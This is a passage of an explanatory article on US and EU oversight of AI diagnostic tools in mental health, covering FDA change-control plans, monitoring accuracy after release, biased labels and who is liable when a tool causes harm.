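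These laws protect people from unqualified advice, but they do not distinguish good tools from bad ones. They ban accurate tools as well as useless ones when no professional is involved, and they let professionals use poor tools for permitted tasks. They could also block tools meant for places with no clinicians, where the case for using them is strongest.

### Approving updates in advance

Device makers must normally return to the FDA whenever a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency approve a set of future changes in one review. The plan describes each change, how it will be developed and tested, and its benefits and risks.

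The plan that the FDA cleared for Canvas Dx in April 2025 permits three kinds of change:

- Cognoa can move the thresholds that separate a positive, a negative and no result, without altering the model.
- It can retrain the model on new data with the same inputs and the same type of model.
- It can add questions for parents, clinicians or the analysts who watch the videos, as long as the child needs no separate test.

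Cognoa must test each change before releasing it, and a new intended use, such as assessing older children, would need a new application. The plan does not allow the device to keep learning by itself in the clinic.

According to the public summary, the purpose of moving the thresholds is to produce results for more children while keeping or improving both predictive values. That is hard to do without changing the model, because the extra results tend to be wrong more often, as the recalculation for the first prescriptions showed. The summary does not include the pass mark for an update.

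The choice of test patients could matter as much as the pass mark. In Cognoa's main trial, 29% of the children were autistic, compared with 55% of the first children prescribed its device. A model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would have a positive predictive value of 62% in the first group and 83% in the second. An update could therefore appear to raise the positive predictive value by 21 points only because the maker tested it on different children. Testing the old and new versions on the same children avoids this.

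This kind of plan suits a model that its maker controls. At the November meeting, the FDA asked how specific a plan could be for generative AI, what limits it should put on automatic updates, and how users would learn of those updates. When a diagnostic product is built on another company's language model, that company may change or withdraw the model on its own schedule. The simplest safeguard is a contract that keeps the same version in place until the product's maker has tested the next one.

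### What to watch after release

Even a tool that never changes can become less accurate as patients, forms and staff change. Makers have to report serious injuries linked to a device, but a wrong diagnosis is rarely recognised as an injury. If a tool misses a child's autism, the parents may not find out for years. Hospitals therefore need to measure performance routinely instead of waiting for complaints.

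| What to track | When it is available | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged, and share with no result | Immediately | Different patients, a new form, a software update |
| Share of flags that clinicians reject, with reasons | Within weeks | Falling accuracy, or clinicians trusting the tool more or less |
| Calibration | Once diagnoses arrive | A new prevalence, or changes in how staff record symptoms |
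| Sensitivity and specificity in each patient group | Months or years | A model that fails some groups |

The flag rate, the share of patients the model flags, is the easiest measure to track because it requires no diagnoses. A model with 80% sensitivity and specificity, used in a general practice where one patient in ten is depressed, flags 26% of patients, or about 130 in a month with 500 patients. The monthly count will usually vary by chance between 110 and 150, so a month with 160 flags is worth investigating. Depression could have become twice as common, or the specificity could have fallen from 80% to 73%, and distinguishing the two requires diagnoses. If depression has become more common, recalibration may be enough.

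In this practice, 69% of flags are wrong, so clinicians who check them properly should reject about that many. A rejection rate of only 20% would more likely mean that clinicians had stopped checking than that the tool was popular and accurate.

Checking a tool's results for a minority group takes much longer than checking them for all patients. A practice that tests 500 patients a month, 50 of whom are depressed, needs two months to collect 100 depressed patients. If a tenth of the depressed patients belong to a minority group, the practice needs about 20 months to collect 100 from that group. Hospitals that share a tool could pool their results, but the average might then hide a problem at one of them.

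### How missing diagnoses hide failure

Clinics usually assess the people the model flags and send the others home, so they learn about its false alarms but little about the people it missed. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are depressed. The model flags 80 of the depressed patients and misses 20. Over the next year, five of those 20 come back and get a diagnosis. The records now show 85 depressed people, 80 of whom the model flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 94% instead of 80%.

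If the model deteriorates and flags only 60 of the 100, and a quarter of the 40 it misses come back, the records show 60 out of 70, or 86%. The true sensitivity has fallen by 20 points but the apparent sensitivity by only eight, and the practice needed a year to see that drop. Before any of the missed patients came back, the apparent sensitivity would have been 100% in both cases.

The remedy is to assess a random sample of the people the model cleared. Few of them are ill, so finding the missed cases takes many interviews. Of the 740 people cleared in the first case, 20 are depressed, so 100 interviews would find about three. With three cases in 100, the 95% interval for the share of depressed people among the cleared runs from 1% to 8.5%, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 56% and 91%. The interviews would take 150 hours and still not show whether the model was failing. A practice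 could interview more of the people who scored just below the cut-off, where most missed cases are likely to be, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

### How flags change the labels

A clinician who knows that the model flagged a patient may be more likely to diagnose depression. If that leads to a diagnosis in a fifth of the 180 people the model wrongly flagged, the records will show 36 extra cases, and the model's positive predictive value will appear to be 45% instead of 31%. If the maker then retrains the model on those records, the model will learn those mistakes as correct answers, and each later version will look more accurate when tested against labels that earlier versions helped to produce.

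Forecasting models have the opposite problem. If a model correctly flags a patient as likely to attempt suicide and staff prevent the attempt, the records show a false alarm. A hospital that retrained the model on those records would teach it to rate similar patients as low-risk.

Clinicians can limit both effects by recording their own diagnosis before they see the result. A hospital can also hide the result for a small random share of patients, as in silent running, and check the model against only those patients' diagnoses. This withholds possibly useful information from some people, so the hospital needs an exception for anyone in danger, and some ethics committees may object. Hiding results is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the tool helps.

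Speakers at the November meeting disagreed about who should check the products. Nicholas Jacobson, who developed a therapy chatbot at Dartmouth, wanted developers to test their own products continually and the FDA to audit the process. Two MIT researchers proposed requiring companies to let outsiders test the models through a software interface, using simulated patients. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with constantly changing products. Outside testing would be the best protection against a maker who reports selectively, but simulated patients can show only how a model responds to them, not whether real patients have changed.

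### Who is responsible

Clarkson asked the speakers who would be accountable when an authorised tool causes harm. Jacobson said developers are mainly responsible when the tool itself is at fault, but that misuse makes responsibility harder to settle. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that in practice the organisations that use AI are usually liable, because technology companies have no equivalent of malpractice insurance. Abrams feared that makers of autonomous tools would use the FDA's authorisation to defend themselves against claims by injured patients.

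In the United States, that fear is better founded for some devices than for others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the FDA's most demanding approval blocks many lawsuits under state law, but it had ruled in 1996 that the simpler 510(k) route generally does not. The law is less settled for devices that came through De Novo review.

The EU is making it easier to sue the makers of these tools. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. A maker can also be liable for a defect that an update introduces. A patient would still have to show that the product was defective, and a tool that misses 20% of cases may not count as defective if it was advertised as doing so.

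In most clinics, the maker, the hospital and the clinician each control a different part of the risk. The maker decides the tool's intended use, evidence and updates, so it should be responsible for false accuracy claims and untested changes. The hospital chooses where to use the tool. If it used an autism diagnostic aid meant for children under six on teenagers, or never checked whether the tool worked locally, the maker could reasonably deny responsibility. The clinician makes the diagnosis and should be able to explain it without citing the software.

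That last duty is fair only if clinicians have time to carry it out. John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, warned against token oversight in which one provider watches a dashboard for five million patients. Chase Chick, whose company runs an app with licensed counsellors on call, wanted rules requiring enough professionals for the number of users. A hospital that gives a psychiatrist two minutes to review each result is in effect letting the software make the diagnosis, even if the software is labelled an aid.
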